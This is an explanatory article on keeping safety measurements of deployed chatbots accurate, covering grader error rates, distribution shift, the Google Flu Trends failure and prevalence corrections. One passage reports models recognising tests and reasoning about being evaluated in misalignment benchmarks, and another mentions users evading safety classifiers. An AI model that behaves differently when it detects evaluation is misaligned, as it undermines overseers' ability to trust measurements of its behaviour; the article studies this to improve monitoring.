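# Keeping safety measurements of deployed AI accurate as users, products and models change

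## What does a safety measurement of a deployed AI system measure, and what can make it wrong?

A safety measurement of a deployed AI system estimates how often something harmful or unintended happens while people use the system. Developers usually sample real conversations and run each through a *grader*, which is a classifier, language model or person that decides whether the conversation has the property of interest. The rate is the number of flagged conversations divided by the number sampled. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published such rates.

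People who measure the safety of a deployed AI system want to know the *prevalence*, the share of some population of users, conversations or messages that actually has the property they are measuring. Their measurement gives them a count of flags, some of which are wrong, in the traffic they chose to sample.

### The parts of a reported rate

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. They found severe potential for this in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The researchers made six choices that affected the 0.076% figure.

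| Part | What it settles | Choice made by Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Whom or what the rate should describe | Consumer conversations on Claude.ai |
| Unit | What counts as one | A conversation |
| Period | The stretch of time | 12 to 19 December 2025 |
| Sampling rule | Which items reach the grader | 1.5 million conversations, minus those a smaller model screened out as irrelevant or malicious |
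| Definition | What makes an item a case | The top level of a scale from "none" through "mild" and "moderate" to "severe" |
| Grader | Who or what decides | Claude Opus 4.5, following written instructions |

Such a number can change twentyfold depending only on what counts as a case. In its summary of the same study, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations and mild ones, such as leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected, at about 1 in 60. Either rate could honestly be reported as how often Claude distorts a user's picture of reality.

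The screening step and the grader also add errors. The screening model keeps almost 90% of the conversations that matter, so roughly one in ten never reaches the grader, Opus 4.5. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate.

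The choice of unit, such as users or messages, is easier to overlook. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a week and 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the rates are 0.15% and 0.03%. (The figures for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are less comparable because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs.) The gap comes mostly from how the rates are calculated. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each in a week, and one of them sends three messages that show signs of mania. The rate is 0.1% by user and 0.015% by message.

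The share of messages that are worrying can fall simply because people send more messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If 1,000 people go from 20 messages each to 30, and the one person in trouble still sends three worrying ones, the rate falls from 0.015% to 0.010%, though nobody is better off. The right unit depends on the purpose of the measurement. Facebook (2019) counted views when it measured rule-breaking posts, so a post seen a million times was a million times likelier to enter the sample than a post seen once. That is a good way to measure how much harmful material people see, but a poor way to count the people who write it.

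Safety measurements also often sample only part of the population they are meant to describe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and anything with a file attached. The paper states that its rates best represent this filtered traffic. People with sensitive problems have an obvious reason to use Temporary Chats, so the sample may well underrepresent sensitive conversations, but nobody can check this from the sample alone. Rates also depend on when they are measured. For the typical category, they varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt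 (the developer's standing instructions to the model) make that comparison harder to interpret.

### An imaginary service

The true rate of harmful advice in a real deployment is unknown, so an invented example can show how measurement errors arise. An imaginary chatbot has 10 million conversations a week. In 0.10% of them, or 10,000, it gives advice that a panel of experts would call harmful. The panel's verdict is the *reference label*, the most trusted judgement available on an item. Experts can't read 10 million conversations, so the developer has a language model grade them all. This grader has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the conversations with harmful advice, and a *specificity* of 99.9%, meaning it leaves 99.9% of the other conversations unflagged.

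| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-cases | 9,990 | 9,980,010 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 17,990 | 9,982,010 | 10,000,000 |

The grader flags 0.18% of conversations, almost double the true rate of 0.10%. Only 8,000 of its 17,990 flags are correct, so its *positive predictive value* (the share of flagged items that are true cases) is 44%. The grader wrongly flags only one in a thousand non-cases, but there are about a thousand non-cases for every true case, so false flags outnumber correct ones. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

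Machine-learning writers usually call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". Precision takes less work to check because it needs reference labels only for flagged items. Meta estimates it by having reviewers re-examine a sample of the posts it has acted on. A review like this would not find any of the 2,000 cases in the table that the grader missed.

As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share follows from three quantities:

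$$\text{flagged share} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

For the imaginary service, the flagged share is 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.0018. The flagged share is guaranteed to equal the prevalence only if the grader makes no errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. With that grader, a model that never answered correctly would still score 30%. One can solve the equation for the prevalence, but only with values of sensitivity and specificity that hold for this week's traffic.

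### Calibrated scores and calibrated rates

Many graders return a probability instead of a yes or no, and "calibrated" then has two easily confused meanings. A *calibrated score* matches the share of true cases among the items that receive it, so 44% of the conversations scored 0.44 are true cases. A *calibrated rate* is an estimate of prevalence in a population that matches the true prevalence within its stated uncertainty. Researchers call estimating prevalence "quantification". *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) treats quantification and score calibration as separate problems, but proves that a perfect solution to either would solve the other.

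A rate can be right even when many of the individual decisions are wrong. If the imaginary grader missed 2,000 cases and wrongly flagged 2,000 other conversations, it would still report the correct rate of 0.10%.

The average of a grader's scores can also become inaccurate when the true rate changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that a classifier can't in general be calibrated on two samples with different prevalence. Suppose the imaginary grader gives each flagged conversation a score of 0.44 and each unflagged one 0.0002. Those scores are correct this week, and their average is the true rate of 0.10%. If harmful advice then doubles to 0.20% of conversations, the scores average only about 0.14%. The estimate misses more than half of the rise, even though the grader works exactly as before.

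### Five causes of error

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. Suppose the imaginary grader catches 90% of harmful advice in English and 60% in other languages. With two thirds of the cases in English, its sensitivity is 80%, as before. If the service grows abroad until only a third are in English, sensitivity drops to 70%, though neither the grader nor the meaning of "harmful" has changed. Real user populations change in this way. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country, and that multimedia use had reached 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image tool in April.

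*Label shift* is a change in the share of true cases while cases and non-cases each look the same as before. For example, an update might make the chatbot give the same kinds of bad advice twice as often. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same because each bad answer is as easy to recognise as before, but the flagged share rises only from 0.18% to 0.26%, so a true increase of 100% looks like an increase of 44%. Positive predictive value rises from 44% to 62%, so a developer who multiplies new flags by last month's positive predictive value will underestimate how many of them are true cases.

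*Concept drift* occurs when the relation between inputs and their correct labels changes. Suppose the chatbot tells users that two medicines are safe to take together, which is sound advice until a new trial finds a dangerous interaction. After that, the same advice is harmful, but a grader trained on the old facts still marks it as safe.

Unlike these three, which start outside the measurement, an *instrument change* is a change to the measurement itself. Someone alters the grader, the definition, the sampling rule or the logging, and the figure moves although behaviour has not changed. If the developer swaps in a newer grader whose specificity is 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the flagged share rises to 0.28%, a bigger rise than the real doubling of harm produced. OpenAI warned that because the events in its mental-health figures are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers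 a great deal, and later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

The last cause is *feedback*, which occurs when the deployed system, or an action taken in response to a measurement, changes the data that later measurements use. For example, OpenAI re-routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This is presumably good for the users concerned, but a rate computed afterwards for one of the other models describes the easier conversations that remain, so the model can seem to improve without having changed.

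Several of these changes can happen at once, which makes it hard to explain a trend. Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and wrote that it "can't pinpoint why". Its user base may have changed, or different kinds of users may have started rating conversations. Better models may have drawn fewer complaints about basic mistakes, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. People may also have become more willing to discuss personal matters with a chatbot. These explanations call for different remedies, and no single method may cover them all. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and found that none of the methods they tried for estimating prevalence handled every kind.

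### Why a benchmark before release is no substitute

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test prompts, avoids some of these problems because the developer knows exactly what is in it. But developers choose the prompts to be hard. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated graders scored its October 2025 model as 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted, against 77% for the previous version. This is decent evidence of improvement, but it does not mean that 9% of such conversations go wrong in real use, and OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Developers can sample typical conversations instead, but harmful advice may be too rare to appear in the sample. A random thousand conversations from the imaginary service would have a 37% chance of containing none.

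Models can also often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations, relying mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style wording. Recognising a test when asked doesn't necessarily mean behaving differently in one. Still, in benchmarks built to catch misaligned behaviour, 1.2% to 26.8% of runs contained explicit reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of production traffic. I don't think we can safely assume that such reasoning never affects the answer.

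Even a perfectly realistic test would cover only the users and products that existed on the day it ran. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reliance on outdated information as a fault that may appear only in real use. The two medicines above are an example, because no test in March could have caught advice that became dangerous in April. The US standards institute NIST reached a similar view of controlled testing in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026).

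### Why nothing signals the error

Unlike a broken web server, which returns an error code, a grader that has become less accurate keeps returning flags, and they still add up to a believable percentage. Suppose harmful advice on the imaginary service doubles to 20,000 conversations a week, mostly in languages the grader handles badly, and its sensitivity falls to 40%. The grader now correctly flags 8,000 conversations and wrongly flags 9,980 others. The flagged share is 0.18%, the same as before, so the developer's chart shows no change.

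A confidence interval doesn't show whether the grader is accurate. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is very large, but it accounts only for random sampling error. If the grader missed half the cases, the interval would be just as narrow around the wrong number.

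The developer can learn whether the grader labeled a conversation correctly only by having experts re-read it. At a prevalence of 0.10%, experts would have to read about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 true cases on which to check the grader's sensitivity. Because checking takes so much reading, a wrong rate can go uncorrected for a long time, as happened at Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries and kept publishing after its figures had diverged from what doctors were reporting.

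## Why did Google Flu Trends fail?

Google Flu Trends was an online service that used Google searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like symptoms. Google launched it in November 2008, extended it to 29 countries and closed it in 2015. Its errors are unusually easy to study because an official figure came out a week or two after each US estimate.

That figure comes from ILINet, a network of medical practices and clinics that reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, members count their patients and those with *influenza-like illness*, meaning symptoms such as fever and cough, whether or not a laboratory has found the virus. From June 2003 to March 2013, they recorded about 230 million visits, of which 4.5 million, or 2%, were for influenza-like illness. The CDC takes one to two weeks to publish each figure, while Google took about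 a day. Google Flu Trends was therefore a *nowcast*, an estimate of a quantity's current value made before the full data arrive.

### How Google chose the search terms

A team from Google and the CDC built the first model, described in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009). They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They divided each count by the total number of searches made in the same place that week, then tested how closely each query on its own followed the ILINet figures. They had 128 weeks of figures between September 2003 and March 2007 for each of nine regions, or 1,152 data points.

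The team ranked the queries by their average correlation with ILINet and added together the top few, then the top few more, checking each total against weeks held back from the fitting. The top 45 queries gave the best match. A single equation then turned searches into illness:

$$\text{logit}(I_t) = \alpha\,\text{logit}(Q_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *I* is the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness in week *t*, *Q* is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The multiplier α was the same for every region and stayed fixed while the model ran. On 42 later weeks not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with ILINet.

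Of the 55 queries ranked just after the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Some were about high school basketball, and the 81st was "oscar nominations". With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points, many queries will match by coincidence, a problem called *overfitting*. The data points were also weaker evidence than 1,152 independent ones, because all nine regions went through the same four winters. Anything Americans search for every winter would fit those four winters and would also pass a test on the fifth. The 45 chosen queries all concerned illness, but the 0.97 correlation could not show whether they followed flu or just the time of year.

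### Spring 2009 and winter 2012/13

In April 2009, a new strain of H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") began to spread in the United States, well outside the usual flu season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much of this outbreak Google's estimates detected. For each week, they calculated the share of visits expected to be for flu-like illness at that time of year without an epidemic, and counted anything above that as excess illness. The excess in Google's estimates was 3% of the excess in ILINet. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%.

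| Period | Model running at the time | ILINet peak | Google peak | Google's excess as a multiple of ILINet's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | 2009 update | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012/13 | 2009 update | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

Google and CDC staff looked for the cause of the 2009 error in the model's search queries. According to *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), 48% of the search volume in the original model was for complications of flu, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling). During the pandemic, people searched for these complications much less than expected from the amount of illness, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following ILINet closely. This is concept drift, because the same volume of searches now corresponded to a different amount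 of illness. ILINet may also have shifted a little, since people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the outbreak.

Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new model used about 160 queries, and its fitting data included the first months of the pandemic. Searches about flu symptoms now made up 69% of the model's search volume, up from 8%. Google also replaced its past estimates with the new model's, so the chart now showed a spring wave that the service had missed at the time. Nationally, the revised estimates captured 94% of the true excess.

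The updated model did fairly well until the moderately severe winter of 2012/13, when it overestimated flu instead of underestimating it. Its estimates peaked at 10.6% of visits, compared with a true peak of 6.1%, and did so three weeks late. Part of that delay comes from ILINet. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) points out that fewer people see a doctor at Christmas, which pushes up the share of visits that are for flu. The number of flu visits peaked two weeks after the share did, only a week before Google's estimate.

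### Why the correlation stayed high

Olson and colleagues also compared how well each model followed ILINet in the period used to fit the model and in live use. They used R², the square of the correlation, which is 1 when two series have a perfect linear relation and 0 when they have none.

| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, live | 2009 update, fitting period | 2009 update, live |
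|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model got worse everywhere once it went live, and in New York it became almost useless. The updated model did better in New York after going live than in its fitting period, probably because the fitting period included the city's huge spring wave, and even the updated model missed most of that wave.

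Within the winter of 2012/13, however, the national R² was 0.90. The estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times, but they rose about 1.91 percentage points for each percentage point that excess illness rose in ILINet. Correlation does not measure an error like this. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the predictions 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with the outcomes 12, 13, 14 and 15.

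Correlation was also a poor measure of how well the model worked in spring 2009. Olson and colleagues calculate an R² of 0.91 for the wave that the original model almost entirely missed. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29, or an R² of about 0.08, for nearly the same months. They excluded two weeks of intense media attention, which may explain much of the difference. A statistic that can depend so heavily on two weeks is weak evidence of whether a surveillance system works.

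A chatbot developer can easily make the same mistake by checking only that its automated estimate of the rate of harmful advice rises and falls with the experts' estimate. A grader that always reports double the true rate would pass this check.

### A changing search engine

David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani gave the best-known diagnosis, blaming overfitting and changes to Google's own search engine. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) note in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The problem had therefore started more than a year before the famous peak.

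Google changes its search engine all the time, and some of those changes affect what people search for. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to look up flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it had begun listing possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". Suppose 1,000 ill people make two flu searches each, and half of them then click on a newly suggested flu search. Flu searches rise from 2,000 to 2,500, and the flu estimate rises with them, even though no more people are ill.

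Lazer's team calls this "blue team" dynamics, meaning that the company running a service changes the data the service produces. The team's evidence is that searches about treating flu, and about telling it apart from a cold, rose and fell with the errors in Google's estimates. That fits the explanation, but people worried by the news might have made the same searches.

In "red team" dynamics, the people being observed manipulate the data for their own ends, as when political campaigns try to make their candidate trend on Twitter. The researchers saw no sign of this in Google Flu Trends. Both kinds of dynamics can affect measurements of a chatbot. A developer that adds suggested follow-up questions changes what users type, and users who learn which words trigger a safety classifier can avoid them.

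The team also asked whether Google's estimates were any better than old CDC figures. Its *lagged-data baseline* predicted the current week from ILINet figures at least two weeks old and the time of year. A combined model added Google's current estimate and its recent errors:

$$F_t = a + b_1 G_t + b_2 F_{t-2} + b_3 (G_{t-2} - F_{t-2}) + b_4 (G_{t-3} - F_{t-3}) + s_t$$

*F* is the ILINet figure, *G* is Google's estimate, *s* is an adjustment for the week of the year, and the other letters are numbers fitted to past data. The two terms in brackets are Google's errors two and three weeks earlier. They help because the errors persisted. If Google's estimate was far too high two weeks ago, it is probably too high now, and the model can subtract the difference.

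On weeks not used for fitting, Google's estimates were off by 0.486 percentage points on average. The lagged-data baseline, which ignored searches, was more accurate, with an average error of 0.311 points. Adding Google's estimates to that baseline cut its error by a quarter, to 0.232 points, so the searches contained useful information about flu that Google was using poorly.

### Did news coverage cause the error?

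Google blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012/13 flu season, which it argued led worried but healthy people to search for flu (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, *Google Disease Trends*, 2013). The model had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but Google had designed it for spikes of three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season. According to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, Google saw more flu-related searches in the United States in early 2013 than ever before.

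Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. In the first week of 2012, a year before the surge, Google's estimate was already about 65% too high. Few people noticed because there was so little flu that the error was only 1.1 percentage points. They also argue that the bird flu scare of 2005/06 and the 2009 pandemic attracted at least as much coverage without causing similar errors. This second argument is weaker than it looks because the 2009 update was fitted to data that included the bird flu winter and the first months of the pandemic, so Google had chosen queries that matched ILINet during those scares. Of these periods, only the autumn of 2009 tested the updated model on new data.

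Judging by Google's own figures, the model also seems to have been out of date. For the week of 13 January 2013, ILINet recorded 4.52% and the live model estimated 10.56%, an error of about 6 points. When Google refitted the same kind of model to data from 2003 to 2012, the estimate for that week fell to 8.21%, which removed about two fifths of the error. A different statistical method, which gives each query its own weight, lowered the estimate to 5.82%. Refitting may have happened to drop queries that people make in response to headlines, so we can't tell from these numbers exactly how much of the error came from an old model and how much from a burst of news. But Google could have avoided much of the error without knowing anything about the news.

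Outsiders can't settle why Google Flu Trends failed because Google never published the list of search queries it used. With the list, they could have checked whether the extra searches used words from the headlines or words that Google's search page had started to suggest. Google had a reason to keep the list secret, since searches for one of the queries went up immediately after the *New York Times* printed it in 2008. But the data Google did publish also caused problems for outsiders. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates actually held the original model's, which they could confirm only from an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive.

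It is unclear even how often Google updated its models. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated them every year. Copeland and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it had not, because the 2009 model was performing well. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, wrote that Google had retrained the original model once a year.

### Repairs that used official figures

Google's next update, in October 2013, lowered the estimates, but Lazer and colleagues found that they were still too high in 23 of the first 31 weeks. The new model's average error was 0.211 points, compared with 0.233 for the lagged-data baseline and 0.085 for the combined model, though with so few weeks none of these differences was statistically significant. They also worried about Google's plan to discount searches when flu was in the news, because a severe epidemic would also increase news coverage.

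A much simpler repair was possible before the 2012/13 season began. Martin and colleagues used only the weekly percentage change in Google's estimate, multiplied it by 0.65, and applied the result to the latest ILINet figure. If ILINet had just reported 4% and Google's estimate had gone from 8% to 10%, a rise of 25%, the corrected estimate would be 4% × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25), or 4.65%. This works because the weekly changes in Google's estimates were roughly right, even though their level was badly wrong. For 2010 to 2013, the correction reduced the sum of squared errors from 177.4 to 12.1, and it put the 2012/13 peak at 5.9%, close to the true 6.1%. Fitting the multiplier only to data from before that season gives almost the same value, 0.66. Google released its own recalibrated model more than nine months after the peak.

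Other researchers rebuilt the whole model so that it would keep adjusting. Santillana (2014), with other researchers, proposed reselecting the queries and updating the model every week as new CDC figures came in. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, developed the idea further. ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", predicts the current ILINet figure from the previous 52 weekly figures and the current volume of 100 search terms:

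$$y_t = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{52} \alpha_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{100} \beta_i\, X_{i,t} + e_t$$

Here *y* is the ILINet share on the logit scale, *X* is the logarithm of each term's search volume and *e* is the error. Every week ARGO re-estimates all the coefficients from the latest 104 weeks. That is too little data to fit 153 coefficients by ordinary regression, so ARGO adds a penalty on large coefficients that sets most of them to zero. On average, 14 of the 100 search terms remain in use. Terms such as "basketball standings" often drop out, and a term that stops following flu loses its weight as newer weeks replace older ones.

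The researchers compared ARGO with Google's estimates and with a naive rule that repeats the previous week's ILINet figure. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, which weights large misses heavily, divided by the naive rule's error.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | Winter 2012/13 | Winter 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
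| Google Flu Trends plus the last three ILINet figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| Previous week's ILINet figure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ARGO's estimate was too low when the 2009 pandemic began because it relied heavily on past flu seasons, but within a week it was giving more weight to search data. Its results held up when the researchers used only the CDC figures available at the time, before later corrections. But they designed and tested it on past seasons, knowing when Google's estimates had been wrong, so the comparison probably overstates ARGO's advantage somewhat. They warn that any abrupt change to the search engine would still affect ARGO's accuracy.

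For the 2014/15 season, Google switched to a model that used CDC figures as the season progressed. Its estimates were more accurate than the naive rule's that winter, as the table shows, which suggests that the change helped. Google announced the end of the service the following year.

### Simple rules and adaptable ones

The naive rule is hard to beat. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who call it the recency heuristic, compared it with every estimate Google had made from March 2007 to August 2015. The rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google's was 0.38. This comparison slightly favored the rule because it used corrected CDC figures, which aren't available at the time. With the figures as first published, the rule was still more accurate, with an error of 0.27 against Google's 0.42. The rule recovers quickly from unexpected changes because it uses only one week of data. For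 the same reason, it can't show that an epidemic has started or peaked until ILINet has reported it.

Gerd Gigerenzer, who co-wrote "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence", concludes that complicated models are the wrong tool when the world can change unexpectedly. His *Psychological AI* (2023) cites a later study in which neural networks and other complex methods couldn't beat the recency rule at estimating flu one to two weeks ahead, though a neural network did best at three to four weeks. The economist Jennifer Castle agrees that every complex model should have to beat a simple rule, but her *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* argues that Gigerenzer and his co-authors confuse simplicity with adaptability.

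The flu results favour Castle. ARGO is far more complicated than Google's model, yet its error was about 40% lower than the recency rule's. Google's original model was simple, with one multiplier and a fixed list of queries, and it failed badly. ARGO and the recency rule both use new official figures every week, which Google's model didn't do until 2014.

Search data also remained useful once researchers corrected the estimates. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) forecast flu one to four weeks ahead, with and without corrected Google estimates. Including the corrected estimates reduced the error in all but two regions. Google's mistake was to publish its estimates for years without adjusting them to the official count.

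All of these repairs depend on ILINet. Google hoped its service would help countries with no official flu tracking, but nobody there could have corrected the 10.6% estimate or known that it was wrong. Chatbot developers are in a similar position, since no outside agency publishes the true rate of harmful advice two weeks later. They have to produce their own reference figures by paying experts to label fresh samples.

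## How do flagged conversations become an estimate of how common a problem is?

A developer can estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful advice from two kinds of evidence. An automated grader can judge every conversation, but many of its flags are wrong. Experts are far more reliable, but they can read only a few thousand conversations. If one in a thousand contains harmful advice, a random sample of that size would include only a few cases. Several statistical methods combine the two kinds of evidence. They differ mainly in what they assume stays the same between the conversations that experts labelled and the traffic the developer wants to describe.

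### Undoing the grader's errors

Let *p* be the prevalence, *q* the flagged share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. In these symbols, the equation for the flagged share is the first line below, and solving it for *p* gives the second:

$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp) = p\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The second line is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the flags that the grader would raise if there were no true cases. The denominator, known as Youden's index or *J*, is the share of cases that the grader flags minus the share of non-cases that it flags. On the imaginary service, the grader flags 0.1799% of conversations. Subtracting the 0.1% expected from false flags leaves 0.0799%, and dividing by 0.799 gives the true rate of 0.10%.

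The raw count of flags is a poor guide to changes in how common a problem is. If harmful advice halves, from 10,000 conversations a week to 5,000, flags fall by only 22%, from 17,990 to 13,995, because the number of false flags stays at about 10,000. The correction recovers the full 50% drop because the grader's error rates have not changed.

The correction fails when the grader's error rates change. If specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.8% while harm stays the same, flags rise by 56%, to 27,980. A developer who still uses the old specificity subtracts too few false flags and reports a prevalence of 0.225%, more than double the true figure. If a better grader instead raises specificity to 99.99%, only 0.09% of conversations get a flag, and subtracting the old false-flag rate of 0.1% gives a negative number of harmful conversations.

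Errors in sensitivity distort the estimate much less than errors in specificity. If sensitivity drops from 80% to 70% and the developer doesn't notice, the corrected estimate is 0.087% instead of 0.10%. This ten-point error lowers the estimate by about an eighth, while an error of a tenth of a point in specificity more than doubles it, because the service has about a thousand non-cases for every case.

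A real change of grader can be much larger than these. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users, the classifier would raise 48% fewer flags than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. Switching to it would therefore cut the number of flags by almost half even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

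Published figures can have the same problem. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The model put 4.90% of them (95% confidence interval 4.84% to 4.95%) in a broad category of conversations that touch on mental health. Only 0.21% met a strict definition, in which a real person explicitly asks for help with a psychological problem.

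The researchers also had people label 370 randomly chosen conversations, and the grader had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% on these. A grader with a specificity of 95% flags 5% of conversations even when none is about mental health. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 4.90% gives an estimate slightly below zero.

That can't be right either. The other accuracy figures in the study, such as a positive predictive value of 67%, imply that the human reviewers counted about one in ten of the 370 conversations as being about mental health. If the reviewers and the grader used the same definition, the reviewers' labels alone put the true share at roughly 7% to 14%, and the published 4.90% is about half of what it should be. They may have used different definitions, but an interval a tenth of a percentage point wide still greatly overstates how precisely anyone knows this number.

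### Why a random sample is not enough

Sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from conversations that both the grader and the experts have judged. The simplest plan is to draw 10,000 conversations at random from this week's traffic and have experts read them all. They would find about 10 cases on the imaginary service. Even without the grader, that count gives an estimated prevalence of 0.10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

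The same sample gives only a rough measure of the grader's accuracy. If the grader flagged 8 of the 10 cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. It would also have flagged about 10 of the 9,990 non-cases, which is compatible with a false-flag rate between 0.05% and 0.18%. Correcting with the lower rate gives a prevalence of 0.16%, and correcting with the higher rate gives slightly less than zero. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than a simple count of the cases that the experts found.

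*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a condition for when this happens. With a large number of expert labels, and unlimited traffic for the language model to grade, the correction beats a simple count only if

$$p(1-p) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-p)\,Sp(1-Sp) + p\,Se(1-Se)}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

The left side measures the random error in counting cases, and the right side measures it in the corrected estimate. For the imaginary service, the right side is about 1.8 times the left, so the developer would need about 18,000 expert labels to make the corrected estimate as precise as a simple count with 10,000. With sensitivity still at 80%, the corrected estimate would have less random error than the count only if specificity exceeded about 99.95%.

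The condition is easiest to meet when about half the items are cases, as in many benchmarks, but language models often fail to meet it even then. The researchers tested seven models on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate better than one based on the same number of human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

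The correction removed most of the bias. For all six chatbots whose win rates the researchers estimated, it brought the estimate closer to the win rate from human votes, and the 95% intervals contained the human-vote rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be tolerable for a win rate near 50% but is far too wide to estimate a rate of 0.10%.

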